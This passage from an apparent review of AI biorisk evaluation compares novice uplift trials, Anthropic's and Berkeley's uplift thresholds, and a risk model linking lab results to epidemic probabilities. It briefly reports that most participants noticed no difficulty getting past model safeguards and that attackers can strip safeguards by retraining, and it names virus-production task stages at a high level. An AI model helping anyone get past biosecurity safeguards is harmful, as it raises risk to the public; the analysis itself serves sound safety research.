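| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% |

Long-Form Virology, in the last row, is the only one of the eight benchmarks on which the models did not help. Everyone who attempted it received the published paper that described the method they needed, so they had to read rather than search. (The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, which makes this result less reliable.) Jasper Götting of SecureBio told the news outlet Transformer, in *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, that a person can usually either type a question and get all the information put together, or search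 for the pieces and probably fail. Here, people already had the main piece, and the benefit disappeared. Uplift on a knowledge task therefore depends heavily on what information the control group already has, which is one reason a limit has to specify the baseline.

Novices with AI models also beat the experts' average score on three of the four benchmarks where one was available, including the Virology Capabilities Test, where the experts averaged 22.2%. The conditions favoured the novices, who had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question. The result shows that novices with good models and plenty of time can match experts working quickly at answering questions, but not that they have gained the experts' broader skills.

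On most tests, the novices did worse than the best model did alone. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, models scored 49.2% by themselves, while novices using models scored 25.3%. Some participants overruled correct answers or could not tell which of two conflicting answers to trust. So the novices failed to use much of the models' ability, even on computer-based tests that required no laboratory skill. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a general test of very hard questions, but a few participants had found its questions online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

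Only ten people took the written tests, which limits how far the result generalises. Each answered many questions, so the researchers could measure the difference between conditions quite precisely for these ten, but another ten might have used the models better or worse. Some participants also had experience in evaluating models or writing prompts, which a typical novice would not have.

Zhang and colleagues were most struck that 89.6% of the participants with AI models gave no indication of difficulty in getting past the safeguards. This does not prove that the safeguards failed, because participants may not have mentioned problems they solved, and a filter may not flag a troubleshooting question on a test. Safeguards also change. When Turner used AI agents to fact-check his review in 2026, he got refusals from nearly every model he tried, although he was only verifying claims about published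 research.

### The large laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial of how AI affects novices' performance in biology. Earlier laboratory studies had been short or had at most ten participants. In the summer of 2025, researchers at the non-profit organisation Active Site recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to AI models as well as the internet. Most of the participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields.

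Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions. They had a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory that included irrelevant materials, but no written procedures and nobody to ask. Their five tasks together served as a proxy for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The first was a preliminary pipetting exercise. The next three formed the core sequence, which was growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus common in gene therapy. The last was measuring RNA. The researchers who assessed the samples did not know who had used AI.

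Four of the 77 participants with AI models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with internet only (6.6%). The success rate with AI models was 0.79 times the rate with internet only, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The best estimate is therefore that the models slightly reduced a novice's chances, but the data are also compatible with the models more than doubling them.

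The same result looks much more conclusive in percentage points. The difference is −1.4 points, with a 95% interval of roughly −10 to +7 by a standard calculation. The trial would easily rule out a breach of a 40-point limit, like the one in the invented case, but it could not rule out a breach if the framework forbade a doubling of the success rate. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the result is either strong evidence of safety or hardly any evidence, depending on the unit used.

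There were signs that AI models helped with individual tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% of participants with AI models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without (p = 0.059). The group with AI models also succeeded about six days earlier on average. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the success rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). Cell culture was the only individual task with a significant difference, and the difference was significant only after people who had dropped out or attended too few sessions were excluded, so it deserves some caution.

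Hong and colleagues then combined the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model chosen after seeing how few people had finished. They estimate that AI raises the success rate on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42. According to their model, there is a 95% probability that the true factor lies between 0.74 and 2.62, and an 85.5% probability that it is above 1. (The upper figure is the same as for the core sequence by coincidence.) Because the range includes no effect and the analysis was not planned in advance, the result does not establish that AI makes novices 1.4 times better.

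They also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of these, a larger share of participants with AI than without it got that far. AI seems to have helped people start and keep going, without helping enough of them finish. More might have finished in a longer trial, but eight weeks of full access to a laboratory is already more than many amateurs could arrange.

Participants did not find the models especially helpful. Both the group with AI and the group without it named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the study, people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Success in cell culture was not predicted by how much text people exchanged with the models or how many images they uploaded.

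The result surprised most of the experts and forecasters who had made predictions. They had expected 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core sequence. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that the organisers deliberately made conditions very hard for novices, and concludes that the outcome gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". That conclusion is fair for lone novices using mid-2025 models, but too strong if extended to other models or other users.

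### Unskilled hands or wrong advice?

One explanation for the poor results is that novices lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill people pick up by working with their hands and watching others. A text-based model can describe sterile technique but can't teach a novice how it feels to do it properly. If tacit knowledge is the main barrier, better models would not help much, and today's high test scores would be less worrying.

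*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on this explanation. In November 2026, a team from SecureBio and RAND went back to the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They focused on the DNA assembly task, in which a participant had to choose the right materials and method at a computer before doing anything by hand.

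In the original analysis, 56 participants with AI had chosen the right materials and only 12 of them completed the task, a success rate of 21% for the manual part. This suggested that most people had failed at the bench. But many of the 56 had requested several candidates, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues counted only 29 participants whose last attempt used materials and a method that could have worked, which puts the success rate at 41% (12 of 29).

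Of the 44 people who seemed to have failed for lack of manual skill, 27 (about 61%) had started with a plan that could not have succeeded, however skilled they were. The models' errors were at least partly responsible. Hong and colleagues had already found that the models often gave wrong answers on this task, and Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told the Hindustan Times that they would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". A novice had little chance of noticing errors that a specialist might have caught.

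The 41% is not an estimate of what all novices would achieve with correct advice, because the 29 may have been more careful or more able than the rest, which would also have helped them at the bench. Of the 29, 17 failed even with a workable approach, so manual skill clearly remained a barrier. The recount covers only the group with AI models, so by itself it does not change the comparison with the control group.

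It matters mainly for newer models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. This at least partly removes one of the two obstacles the trial revealed. Because the finding concerns only the quality of the advice, it does not show that novices would now succeed more often. But a developer who cites the 2025 trial as evidence that a 2026 model is safe would have to explain why better advice makes no difference.

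### How a high score and a failed experiment can both be true

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, compares the studies by Zhang et al. and Hong et al. and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. That is probably right, but the two studies also differ in their participants, the time allowed and what counted as success. Several mechanisms could produce the gap, and not all have the same implications for safety.

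In a benchmark question, an expert has already identified the problem, described it in technical terms and left out irrelevant details. A novice whose cells are dying has to notice that something is wrong, decide which details matter and describe them before the model can help. Hong and colleagues point out that a novice may also be unable to recognise a bad answer or think of the right follow-up question.

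A second reason for the gap is that benchmarks score each answer separately, while a laboratory sequence succeeds only if every step does. Suppose, for illustration, that novices succeed 60% of the time at each of two steps and 20% of the time at a third. If the steps are independent, 7.2% of novices complete the sequence. If a model raises success at each of the two easier steps to 75% but doesn't help with the hard one, completion rises only to 11.3%. Researchers would need around 800 people in each group, about ten times as many as in Active Site's trial, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

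In the real trial, the hard step was DNA assembly. Only 12 of the 77 participants with AI completed it, so at most 12 could have completed the core sequence, however much the models helped with the cells. But if a newer model gives correct advice on the hardest step, completion of the whole sequence could rise quickly, even if the model's average benchmark score has hardly changed.

People also need time to learn how to use a model. Participants in the laboratory trial received four hours of training, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model diagnose a failed experiment. It is uncertain whether images would have helped them, because the people who uploaded more did no better in cell culture. A METR post by one of the trial's authors adds that outside developers can take months to build tools that make a model more useful. On this view, trials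 may underestimate what a determined person could achieve later with the same model.

The laboratory trial may also overstate what an attacker could achieve. It supplied the equipment, the materials and a safe place to work, all of which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. It tested the tasks separately and simplified some of them. The models ran without the safety filters that ordinary users face. Even success at all five tasks would not show that someone could set up a laboratory and carry out the whole process unaided.

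### What the studies can rule out

Small samples weaken reassuring results most, as with RAND's 15 teams. They also make alarming results less reliable, because studies that find a large difference attract more attention, and chance often contributes to that difference. The laboratory trial had many participants for this field, but only nine completed the core sequence. Four were in the AI group and five in the control group, so one more success in the AI group would have made the counts equal.

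Hong and colleagues had expected the task to be much easier, with 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group succeeding. About 75 people per group would have been enough to detect a difference that large. With the success rate they observed in the control group, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

A longer trial, an easier final task or credit for partial progress would all produce more successes to compare. Each also has a drawback for anyone who wants to set a limit. Partial progress is easier to measure than completion, but someone who gets two-thirds of the way to a weapon may never complete one. The counts of intermediate steps are useful as an early warning, especially when 21 of 22 point in the same direction, but they can't be treated as a probability of success.

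Null results become outdated more easily than positive ones. If novices gained a great deal from mid-2025 models, they will probably gain at least as much from better ones, unless developers have since made the safeguards more effective. But a null result applies only to the models that participants used, and the next model may help novices. According to METR, developers released four new frontier models during Active Site's trial.

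The baseline also becomes outdated. Zhang's and Hong's control groups had to use search engines with the AI-generated answers switched off. This is the right comparison for a limit measured against the resources available in 2021 or 2023. It is less useful for judging what a new model adds for someone today, who already has other AI models and gets AI summaries from an ordinary search.

METR proposes running laboratory trials about every six months, alongside the faster tests that developers run for each release. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million METR gives for LAB-Bench, a leading biology benchmark. But the trial took four people more than a year to set up and run, and METR sees a shortage of skilled staff as a greater obstacle than cost. Between trials, developers would have to use benchmarks to judge whether the last laboratory result still applied. METR accepts the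 delay between trials only where a developer can strengthen a model's safeguards after release, which excludes open-weight models.

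## Can a limit be set on uplift itself?

A developer could set a limit on uplift without estimating how many attacks will happen, and treat any model above the limit as too dangerous. The Berkeley group proposed figures for such a limit in February 2025, and Anthropic has used its own figures in testing its Claude models. The two sets measure uplift differently, so a model can pass one and fail the other.

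### The Berkeley limits

Raman and colleagues propose that developers treat a model as an intolerable risk if it reaches any of the following limits at any relevant stage of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack:

- If evaluators estimate an attacker's probability of success, the limit is an increase of 25 percentage points.
- If they rate the accuracy, completeness or another key quality of an attack plan on a scale from 0 to 100%, the limit is again an increase of 25 points.
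- If they measure the effect in other terms and compare it with expert performance, the limit is half the distance from an unaided non-expert to an expert, as long as that is at least 10 points.

These increases are absolute, so a rise from 20% to 45% reaches the 25-point limit but a rise from 20% to 25% does not.

Developers already collect such data. Before Meta released its Llama 3 models, teams wrote fictitious plans for a biological or chemical attack, using either the internet alone or the internet and a model. Experts then scored four stages of each plan for qualities such as scientific accuracy, detail and probability of success. A developer could apply the 25-point limits to such scores without designing a new type of trial.

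The halfway limit is stricter than the 25-point limits only when novices and experts are less than 50 points apart. If novices score 20% and experts 80%, the halfway point is 50%, a gain of 30 points, so the 25-point limits are stricter. The 10-point minimum matters when novices and experts are less than 20 points apart. Without it, on a test where novices score 20% and experts 30%, a gain of 5 points would make a model intolerable.

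An evaluator may also have to choose which limit applies. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices' average score on the Virology Capabilities Test rose from 5.1% to 27.7% with AI models, while experts averaged about 22%. The gain of 22.6 points is just under the limit of 25 if the test counts as a measure of accuracy. But if it counts as a comparison with experts, the models are far over the limit, because the novices closed more than the whole gap. Raman and colleagues apply each limit "where applicable", but this does not settle how to classify a knowledge test, or whether such a test represents a stage of an attack at all.

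The limits provide a figure that most frameworks lack, but the Berkeley group does not specify the tasks, and it warns that the starting level will differ widely between novices and experts. It considers internet search a suitable baseline for people with little technical training, and suggests adding specialist textbooks and other documents that are not online for highly skilled attackers.

The group states its thresholds for cyber attacks only in words, such as a model having enough expertise to help create highly sophisticated attacks. It suggests that a firm limit may be appropriate earlier for weapons than for cyber attacks, because new physical defences often take longer and cost more to develop than a software patch.

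### Detectable, substantial and severe

Raman and colleagues distinguish three sizes of increase. A detectable increase is one that a good evaluation can pick up, for example 10% on a single quality such as accuracy. A substantial increase is larger, and the limits above are their attempt to quantify it. An increase is severe if it brings a non-expert to expert level.

They do not want an increase to count as intolerable merely because it is detectable. If it did, developers who built more sensitive tests would be more likely to fail them, and so would have a reason to keep their tests crude. A small increase should instead lead the developer to test more thoroughly and invest in safeguards before the increase becomes substantial.

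The limits are set at the substantial level to leave a margin of safety below the severe level. With novices at 20% and experts at 80%, the developer would have to act once novices with the model reached 45%, 35 points below expert performance. The margin is needed because testers may fail to draw out everything a model can do, and because attackers can often get around safeguards or remove them by retraining the model. The Berkeley group considers this margin especially important for open-weight models, which users can improve after release. Anthropic's 2024 *Claude 3 Model Card* gives the first of these reasons for adding a margin to the company's own evaluation thresholds.

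The group's terms are not entirely consistent. In a footnote, it calls substantial increases "critical" and places them clearly below the intolerable level, but its proposal for weapons treats a substantial increase as intolerable. The two passages are compatible if the proposal is a rule about when to act, because the developer would then treat 25 points as intolerable without claiming to know that real danger starts there.

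### Anthropic's lines and bands

According to Raman and colleagues, an earlier Anthropic evaluation report had a Yellow Line at a 25-point increase in accuracy and a Red Line at the point where a non-expert reaches expert level. The Berkeley group modelled its 25-point limit on the Yellow Line, but Anthropic had described the Red Line as a "substantial lowering of barriers". The two organisations therefore used "substantial" for very different amounts of help. In the example with novices at 20% and experts at 80%, help becomes substantial at 45% under the Berkeley limit and at 80% under Anthropic's Red Line.

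Anthropic later added limits expressed as ratios. According to the threat analysis in its system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a total uplift of 5 times or more in a "real-world" uplift trial would mean significant additional risk, while an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable. Results between 2.8 and 5 times fall into neither category.

The figures apply to Anthropic's 2025 threshold for AI help to people with basic technical backgrounds. When testing for it, the company focuses on the biological threats with the largest consequences, such as pandemics. Its control groups have internet access because, as Anthropic explains elsewhere, AI's usefulness should be measured against the most easily accessible alternative.

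Anthropic gave participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and consultants at Deloitte graded the plans. The company acknowledges that this is a much weaker test than a real-world trial, since a real attacker also needs practical skill, materials and persistence. It adopted similar bands anyway, to be conservative.

That choice is conservative if models help more with writing than with the rest of an attack. But a ratio also depends on how well people do without the model. In the trial of Claude Opus 4, the control group averaged 25%, so even if everyone with the model had written a perfect plan, the ratio would have been only 4, which is below the upper band.

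The card for Claude Opus 4 gives an alternative to the factor of 5, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. This most plausibly means an average score of 80% in the group with the model, because a gain of 80 points from 25% would also have been impossible. For the earlier trial, Anthropic had registered an average of 80% in advance as a sign that the model had crossed the threshold. On that reading, the upper limit in the Opus 4 trial was a ratio of 3.2 (80% divided by 25%) rather than 5.

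The table compares the results that Anthropic published for three models. The last two columns are simple calculations from the average scores.

| Model and participants | Average without the model | Average with the model | Ratio | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, outside participants | 24% | 50% | 2.1 | 26 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic staff | 27% | 57% | 2.1 | 30 points |
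| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25% | 42% | 1.7 | 17 points |
| Claude Opus 4 | 25% | 63% | 2.5 | 38 points |

Every ratio is below 2.8, so on average all three models are in Anthropic's acceptable band. Yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 exceed the Berkeley limit of 25 points. Anthropic judged Claude 3.7 Sonnet to be far enough from the threshold, partly because of its ratio. If Anthropic had applied the Berkeley limit to the same trial, it would have had to treat the model as an intolerable risk. Anthropic considered Claude Opus 4's result too close to the threshold to rule out danger, although its ratio was in the acceptable band.

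### Two trials with opposite verdicts

Two hypothetical trials show why the rules give different results. In each, novices attempt a task at which experts succeed 80% of the time. The model raises the novices' success rate from 2% to 12% in the first trial and from 20% to 50% in the second.

| Measure | From 2% to 12% | From 20% to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio | 6 | 2.5 |
| Anthropic's bands | Significant additional risk | Acceptable |
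| Gain | 10 points | 30 points |
| Berkeley's 25-point limit | Below | Above |
| Share of the distance to expert level | 13% | 50% |
| Berkeley's halfway limit | Below | Reached |

Anthropic's bands and the Berkeley limits lead to opposite conclusions about both trials, mostly because of the success rate without the model. When that rate is 6.25%, a 25-point gain and a fivefold increase both bring it to 31.25%. A model reaches the fivefold limit first when the starting rate is lower, and the 25-point limit first when it is higher. Above a starting rate of 20%, a model can't reach the fivefold limit because its success rate would have to exceed 100%.

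### Which scale tracks danger better?

Percentage points would be the better measure if a trial reproduced a whole attack. Suppose 100 groups each attempt an attack. A model that raises the success rate from 2% to 12% adds 10 successful attacks, while one that raises it from 20% to 50% adds 30. The second model does three times as much additional harm, even though it multiplies the success rate by only 2.5, compared with 6 for the first.

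But trials test only part of an attack, and their success rates depend on how hard the researchers make the task. Suppose both trials represent the same step of the same attack, but one team chose a harder version. The starting rates of 2% and 20% would then reflect the difficulty of the tests and be little guide to how often real attackers succeed. If other evidence suggests that attackers without AI would succeed about once a century, a sixfold improvement would mean six successes a century and a 2.5-fold improvement would mean two or three. An analyst who has an estimate of the existing risk needs the ratio to update it, which may be why Anthropic's threat analysis produced one.

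This calculation assumes that the model does not affect the other steps or the number of people who try. It also needs a reliable ratio, which is hard to get when few people succeed without the model. With 50 people in each group, the trial with the lower success rates would have one success without the model and six with it. One more success without the model would cut the ratio from 6 to 3 and move the result out of the upper band, while the gain would fall only from 10 percentage points to 8. If nobody succeeded without the model, the ratio would be undefined.

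Distance to expert level helps interpret a score on an unfamiliar test. A novice who scores 50% is close to expert level if experts score 55%, but far from it if they score 95%. The measure is most useful when the experts could carry out the dangerous task and had a fair chance to show this on the test.

A halfway limit is misleading if the expert baseline is poor. The experts who took the Virology Capabilities Test had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. If they had averaged 60% with more time, the novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues would, with the same scores, have covered about 41% of the distance to the experts and stayed below the limit.

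### Testing the average or the upper end

The limits also need to specify whether they apply to the average uplift or to the upper end of its confidence interval. Raman and colleagues do not choose between the two, but their wider argument favours the upper end. They want developers to demonstrate that a model is safe instead of waiting for others to find problems, and a low average from a small trial is weak evidence of safety.

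The number of participants needed to meet the stricter rule depends on how close the model is to the limit. Suppose that 20% of novices succeed without help and that a developer wants an 80% chance that the upper end of a 95% interval will fall below the 25-point limit. If the model has no effect, the developer needs about 40 people per group. If it adds 15 points, the developer needs about 300 per group, and if it adds 20 points, about 1,250. A model just under the limit will probably fail if the developer can't recruit that many people, so the stricter rule itself adds a margin of safety.

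Anthropic had 8 to 10 people per group. If the spread it reports around each average is a standard deviation, and each group had nine people, the 95% interval is roughly 25 to 51 points for the gain from Claude Opus 4 and about 1.7 to 3.7 for the ratio. The average ratio of 2.5 is below Anthropic's limit of 2.8, but the upper end of the interval is above it. This fits the company's conclusion that it could not rule out danger.

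For Claude Sonnet 4, the same calculation gives a gain of 5 to 29 points and a ratio with an upper end of about 2.6. The model would meet the ratio limit even under the stricter rule, but it would meet the Berkeley limit only on its average.

Many developers have no such intervals. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of the non-profit's comparison of seven developers, credits only Anthropic with such a trial, although OpenAI and Meta had run similar studies on earlier models. A developer that tests its model without human participants has no measurement to compare with a limit on human uplift.

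### Applying the limits to the laboratory trial

Anthropic's bands apply to total uplift in acquiring a weapon, and the Berkeley limits apply to estimated attack success or ratings of attack plans. Neither set of figures was meant for the laboratory trial reported by Hong and colleagues, whose tasks stood in for only part of one process.

On the core sequence of tasks, the upper end of the interval for the difference is about +7 points, far below 25. It is also below the 10-point minimum in the halfway rule, so the models pass that rule no matter how well experts would have done.

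They pass the ratio limit by much less, because the upper end of the ratio's interval was 2.62, just below the limit of 2.8. If one more of the 77 people with AI had completed the sequence, the upper end would have been about 3.1, and a developer using the stricter rule would have had to call the result unresolved. That extra success would have moved the percentage-point interval by only about one point.

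However, the Berkeley limits apply at any relevant stage, so an evaluator also has to look at the tasks separately. In cell culture, the gain from 55.3% to 68.8% is well under the limit on average, but its 95% interval runs from about −2 to +28 points, so the models don't pass the stricter rule. If the true gain was 13.5 points, the researchers would have needed about 270 people per group to have a good chance of settling the matter.

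The ratio limit is no use for this task, because the highest possible ratio from a starting rate of 55.3% is 1.8. Every model would be in the acceptable band, including one that enabled every novice to succeed.

Whether cell culture is a "stage" depends on how finely the evaluator divides the process. Hong and colleagues also counted progress through 22 smaller steps. An evaluator who treated each of those steps as a stage would have many more chances to find a 25-point gain in at least one.

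### Are these limits "good, not perfect"?

Raman and colleagues anticipate some of these difficulties. They call their figures provisional and argue that, with so little data, developers should aim for thresholds that are "good, not perfect" and err on the side of safety. This argument is a strong reply to the objection that the numbers are arbitrary, but a weaker one to objections about how the limits work.

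The numbers are somewhat arbitrary. The Berkeley group does not derive its 25 points from any amount of harm, and in similar planning studies Gupta and colleagues chose 10% of the scale as their minimum for a material increase. Anthropic's 2.8 looks more exact and comes from a threat analysis, but Anthropic gives no calculation alongside it that an outsider could check.

Even an arbitrary figure would answer one complaint about current practice. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a forum post, objects that Google DeepMind doesn't reveal its thresholds or what exactly would change its mind.

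Task difficulty is a more serious problem. Suppose a model always multiplies the odds of success by four. On a very hard task it raises success from 1% to 3.9%, on a moderate one from 20% to 50%, and on an easy one from 90% to 97.3%. The gains are about 3, 30 and 7 percentage points, so the model exceeds the Berkeley limit only on the moderate task. A developer could pass by choosing a task that is too hard or too easy.

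Grading can have a similar effect. Anthropic first reported an uplift of about 2.1 times for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then gave 1.53 in the later card, under Deloitte's updated rubric. The new grading may well be more accurate, but the drop was larger than the difference between 1.53 and the 1.70 reported for Claude Sonnet 4. A limit is stable only if the developer fixes the task and the rubric along with the number, and regrades old results when either changes.

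The Berkeley limits also treat 25 points of plan quality as equal to 25 points of success probability. In Anthropic's trials of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one participant using the model scored 91%, yet Anthropic reports that nobody produced a convincing plan without critical failures. With Claude Opus 4, the average score rose by 38 points, but every participant's plan still had a critical failure. A large gain in plan quality may therefore add little or nothing to the probability of success. Here the limit errs on the side of safety, as intended.

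Using one limit for every stage can produce errors in both directions. Suppose an attack has four independent stages and a model raises the success rate at each from 40% to 60%. Each gain is 20 points, below the limit. The chance of completing all four rises from 2.6% to 13%, which makes a successful attack five times as likely. But that gain is only about 10 points, so the model stays below the limit for the whole attack as well.

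Conversely, a model might add 30 points at a stage that most attackers could already manage, and nothing at the stage where they fail. If the easy stage goes from 60% to 90%, the overall chance of success rises by half but remains tiny because of the hard stage. The model would be intolerable under the Berkeley limit, although it adds far less to the overall risk than the model that helps at all four stages.

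Testing many stages also produces false alarms if the developer looks only at averages. Suppose a model has no effect, half the participants succeed at each stage, and each group has ten people. Chance alone produces a gain of at least 25 percentage points about 13% of the time. Across five independent stages, the probability of at least one such result is about 50%. Larger groups make these false alarms less likely, which is another reason to treat the number of participants as part of the limit.

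A false alarm at least errs on the side of safety, but the errors in the four-stage example and in the invented trial in which success rises sixfold, from 2% to 12%, do not. The 25-point limit is lenient where success is rare, as it was in the laboratory trial. A model could have raised completion of the core sequence in that trial from 6.6% to 31%, nearly a fivefold increase, and still have passed.

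A developer could use both scales, treating a model as over the limit if it adds 25 points, or if it multiplies success by five and adds at least a few points. With that minimum gain, a rise from one success to five in a very large trial would not count as a breach. Both invented trials would then be over the limit, but someone would have to choose another number.

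## Can biological test results be converted into a probability of mass deaths?

To derive its 25-point limit from an amount of harm, the Berkeley group would have had to estimate how many people might attempt an attack, how much an AI model would improve their chances and how many deaths would follow. Luca Righetti of GovAI, a non-profit that researches how to govern advanced AI, attempted this for one kind of biological attack in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025). He estimates that a gain of 10 percentage points in a particular laboratory trial, together with better attack planning, would raise the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to about 1%. The 90% range for the second figure is 0.15% to 13%.

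### A lone attacker and three barriers

Righetti defines a lone attacker as one person, or a group of up to five, who wants to cause harm and does not take orders from a state or terrorist organisation. He defines an epidemic as an outbreak of a contagious disease that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. These definitions exclude state programmes, larger groups, chemical weapons and non-contagious agents such as anthrax, so he suggests treating the result of the calculation as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI with the same abilities.

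He chose this case partly because a contagious agent could kill far more people than most other agents, although biological attacks killed only nine people between 1970 and 2019, according to a study he cites. Lone attackers are also among the least capable today, so AI could improve their chances more than those of a state laboratory.

Three barriers currently make such an attack very unlikely. The attacker has to identify a virus that would spread, make it in a laboratory, and handle the operation around it, from obtaining materials to avoiding the police. For each barrier, Righetti names a test result that would indicate that AI had lowered it:

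- For identifying a virus, an expert red team produces a design that most members of a panel of judges think is likely to cause an outbreak comparable to COVID-19.
- For laboratory work, a randomised trial finds that AI enables 10 percentage points more STEM graduates to make an influenza virus within three months.
- For the operation, a randomised trial finds that STEM graduates with AI write attack plans that judges score at 7 out of 9 on average. In RAND's exercise with 2023 models, teams with only the internet scored 3.5.

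His main scenario combines the laboratory and operational results. He specifies the laboratory trial more completely than the developers' frameworks specify any threshold. The trial has 100 participants with STEM degrees. The control group has the internet and AI models of roughly 2023 quality, while the other group has the best current models, including versions that don't refuse risky questions. Everyone gets access to a basic laboratory and $100,000 to spend, with a financial reward for success.

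Righetti's trial would still be too small to confirm a gain of 10 percentage points from AI. He assumes that 1% of graduates can make the virus now, so with 50 people in each group, such a gain would typically produce five or six successes with AI and one or none without it. Five successes against none is not quite significant at the 5% level (p = 0.056 on Fisher's exact test). He avoids the problem by assuming that another team replicates the finding. A developer would have to pay for that second trial or recruit more people.

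### The six parameters

The calculation multiplies six numbers: how many people have the education and money, what share of them could make the virus, what share could also manage the operation, what share would try in a given year, how likely a release is to become an epidemic, and how many people an epidemic would kill. People count as having the money if they can spend somewhere between $10,000 and $100,000 on equipment. Righetti estimates the first four numbers separately for biologists with laboratory PhDs, STEM graduates and everyone else.

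The table shows his central values. Where a cell has two figures, the second applies in the main scenario.

| Parameter | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could make the virus | 20%, then 40% | 1%, then 11% | 0.05%, then 1% |
| Share of those who could also manage the operation | 65% | 26% | 26% |
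| Share who would try each year | 0.3 per million | 0.03, then 0.06 per million | 0.01, then 0.02 per million |
| Chance that a release becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Average deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

The report's detailed parameter section is better for checking the arithmetic than its summary tables, which differ from it in places. The tables label the operational row as the share of people "caught or otherwise stopped", but the figures are success rates. For graduates, the report gives this success rate as 26%, 33% and 50% in different places. The share of the "others" group able to make the virus is 0.1% in the summary and 0.05% in the parameter section, but this makes almost no difference to the result.

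The number of people is the best-supported input. Righetti took US statistics on degrees, allowed for older graduates whose skills might be out of date, and scaled the total up to a worldwide estimate.

Experts disagree much more about laboratory success. Some he interviewed thought even a biologist with a PhD would struggle with a virus outside their speciality, while others thought most novices could succeed with online resources and courses. From data on terrorist plots, with studies of diets and gym memberships as a rough check, he estimated that the number of people still trying halves each time the duration doubles. Only about 16% of those who try for a month would continue for six months, yet people who persist for at least six months account for 85% of the graduates' expected successes. An AI model would therefore have to speed novices up a great deal, so that they succeed within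 three to six months, before most give up.

To estimate the operational success rate, Righetti compared terrorist plots, elaborate robberies and attempts to assassinate US presidents. He then raised the estimate for novices because any novice who had succeeded in the laboratory would probably be unusually capable.

The share of people who would try is the least certain of the six. Past cases of terrorists seeking unconventional weapons suggest that about 0.01 STEM graduates per million would try each year, and a comparison with presidential assassination attempts suggests about 0.1. Experts and forecasters surveyed gave answers of up to 100 per million. Righetti gave the survey less weight because some answers seemed unreasonably high to him and may have come from misunderstanding the question. He may well be right, but a reader who trusted the survey would calculate a much higher risk from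 the same laboratory result.

The 20% chance of an epidemic also combines several judgements. Righetti assumes a 40% chance that a suitable virus is already known, a 50% chance that the attacker identifies it, and an 80% chance that it then spreads. Multiplying these gives 16%, which he rounds up. He relied partly on private conversations and left out details that might help an attacker. The omission is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from checking the figure. To estimate deaths, he was able to use the long record of natural epidemics.

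### From a laboratory result to expected deaths

Before the AI scenario, the central values imply that 19,500 biologists with PhDs (150,000 × 20% × 65%) could make the virus and manage the operation. At 0.3 attacks per million people, they would carry out 0.0059 attacks a year. The same steps give 0.0016 attacks for STEM graduates and 0.0003 for everyone else. Multiplying the total by the 20% chance that an attack causes an epidemic gives an annual probability of 0.15%, or about one epidemic every 650 years.

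With the scenario's higher values, the result is 1.1%. Righetti's published figures, 0.15% and 1.05%, are the medians of 100,000 runs of a simulation that draws each parameter at random from its range. A simple multiplication will therefore not always come this close to them.

Multiplying the annual probability by the average number of deaths does not reproduce the published estimate of deaths per year. A probability of 0.15% and an average of 2.5 million deaths would give 3,750 deaths a year, but the published figure is 2,000, with a range of 146 to 35,000. In the scenario, it rises to 14,000, with a range of 1,200 to 305,000. A few very large epidemics raise the 2.5 million average, whereas both published figures are medians, meaning that half the simulation runs gave more deaths and half gave fewer.

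Righetti calls these medians "expected deaths", but that term usually means an average. If the simulation results are roughly lognormal, as the published ranges suggest, the averages are about four times as high, at around 8,000 and 58,000 deaths a year. He values the 12,000 additional deaths at about $100 billion a year. Weighing the additional deaths against the cost of safeguards would require the difference between the averages, which is nearer 50,000.

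If AI also helped attackers identify a suitable virus, Righetti would raise the chance of an epidemic to 30% and the average number of deaths to 10 million. The annual probability would then rise only slightly further, to 1.3%, but the median number of deaths would reach 52,000 a year.

### Which assumptions drive the result?

The laboratory trial would measure only one of the changes in the scenario, the graduates' success rate. The next table adds the changes one at a time, using the central values.

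| Change | Annual probability of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| None | 0.15% |
| Graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| PhDs' laboratory success doubles | 0.58% |
| Others' laboratory success rises to 1% | 0.68% |
| Graduates and others become twice as likely to try | 1.13% |

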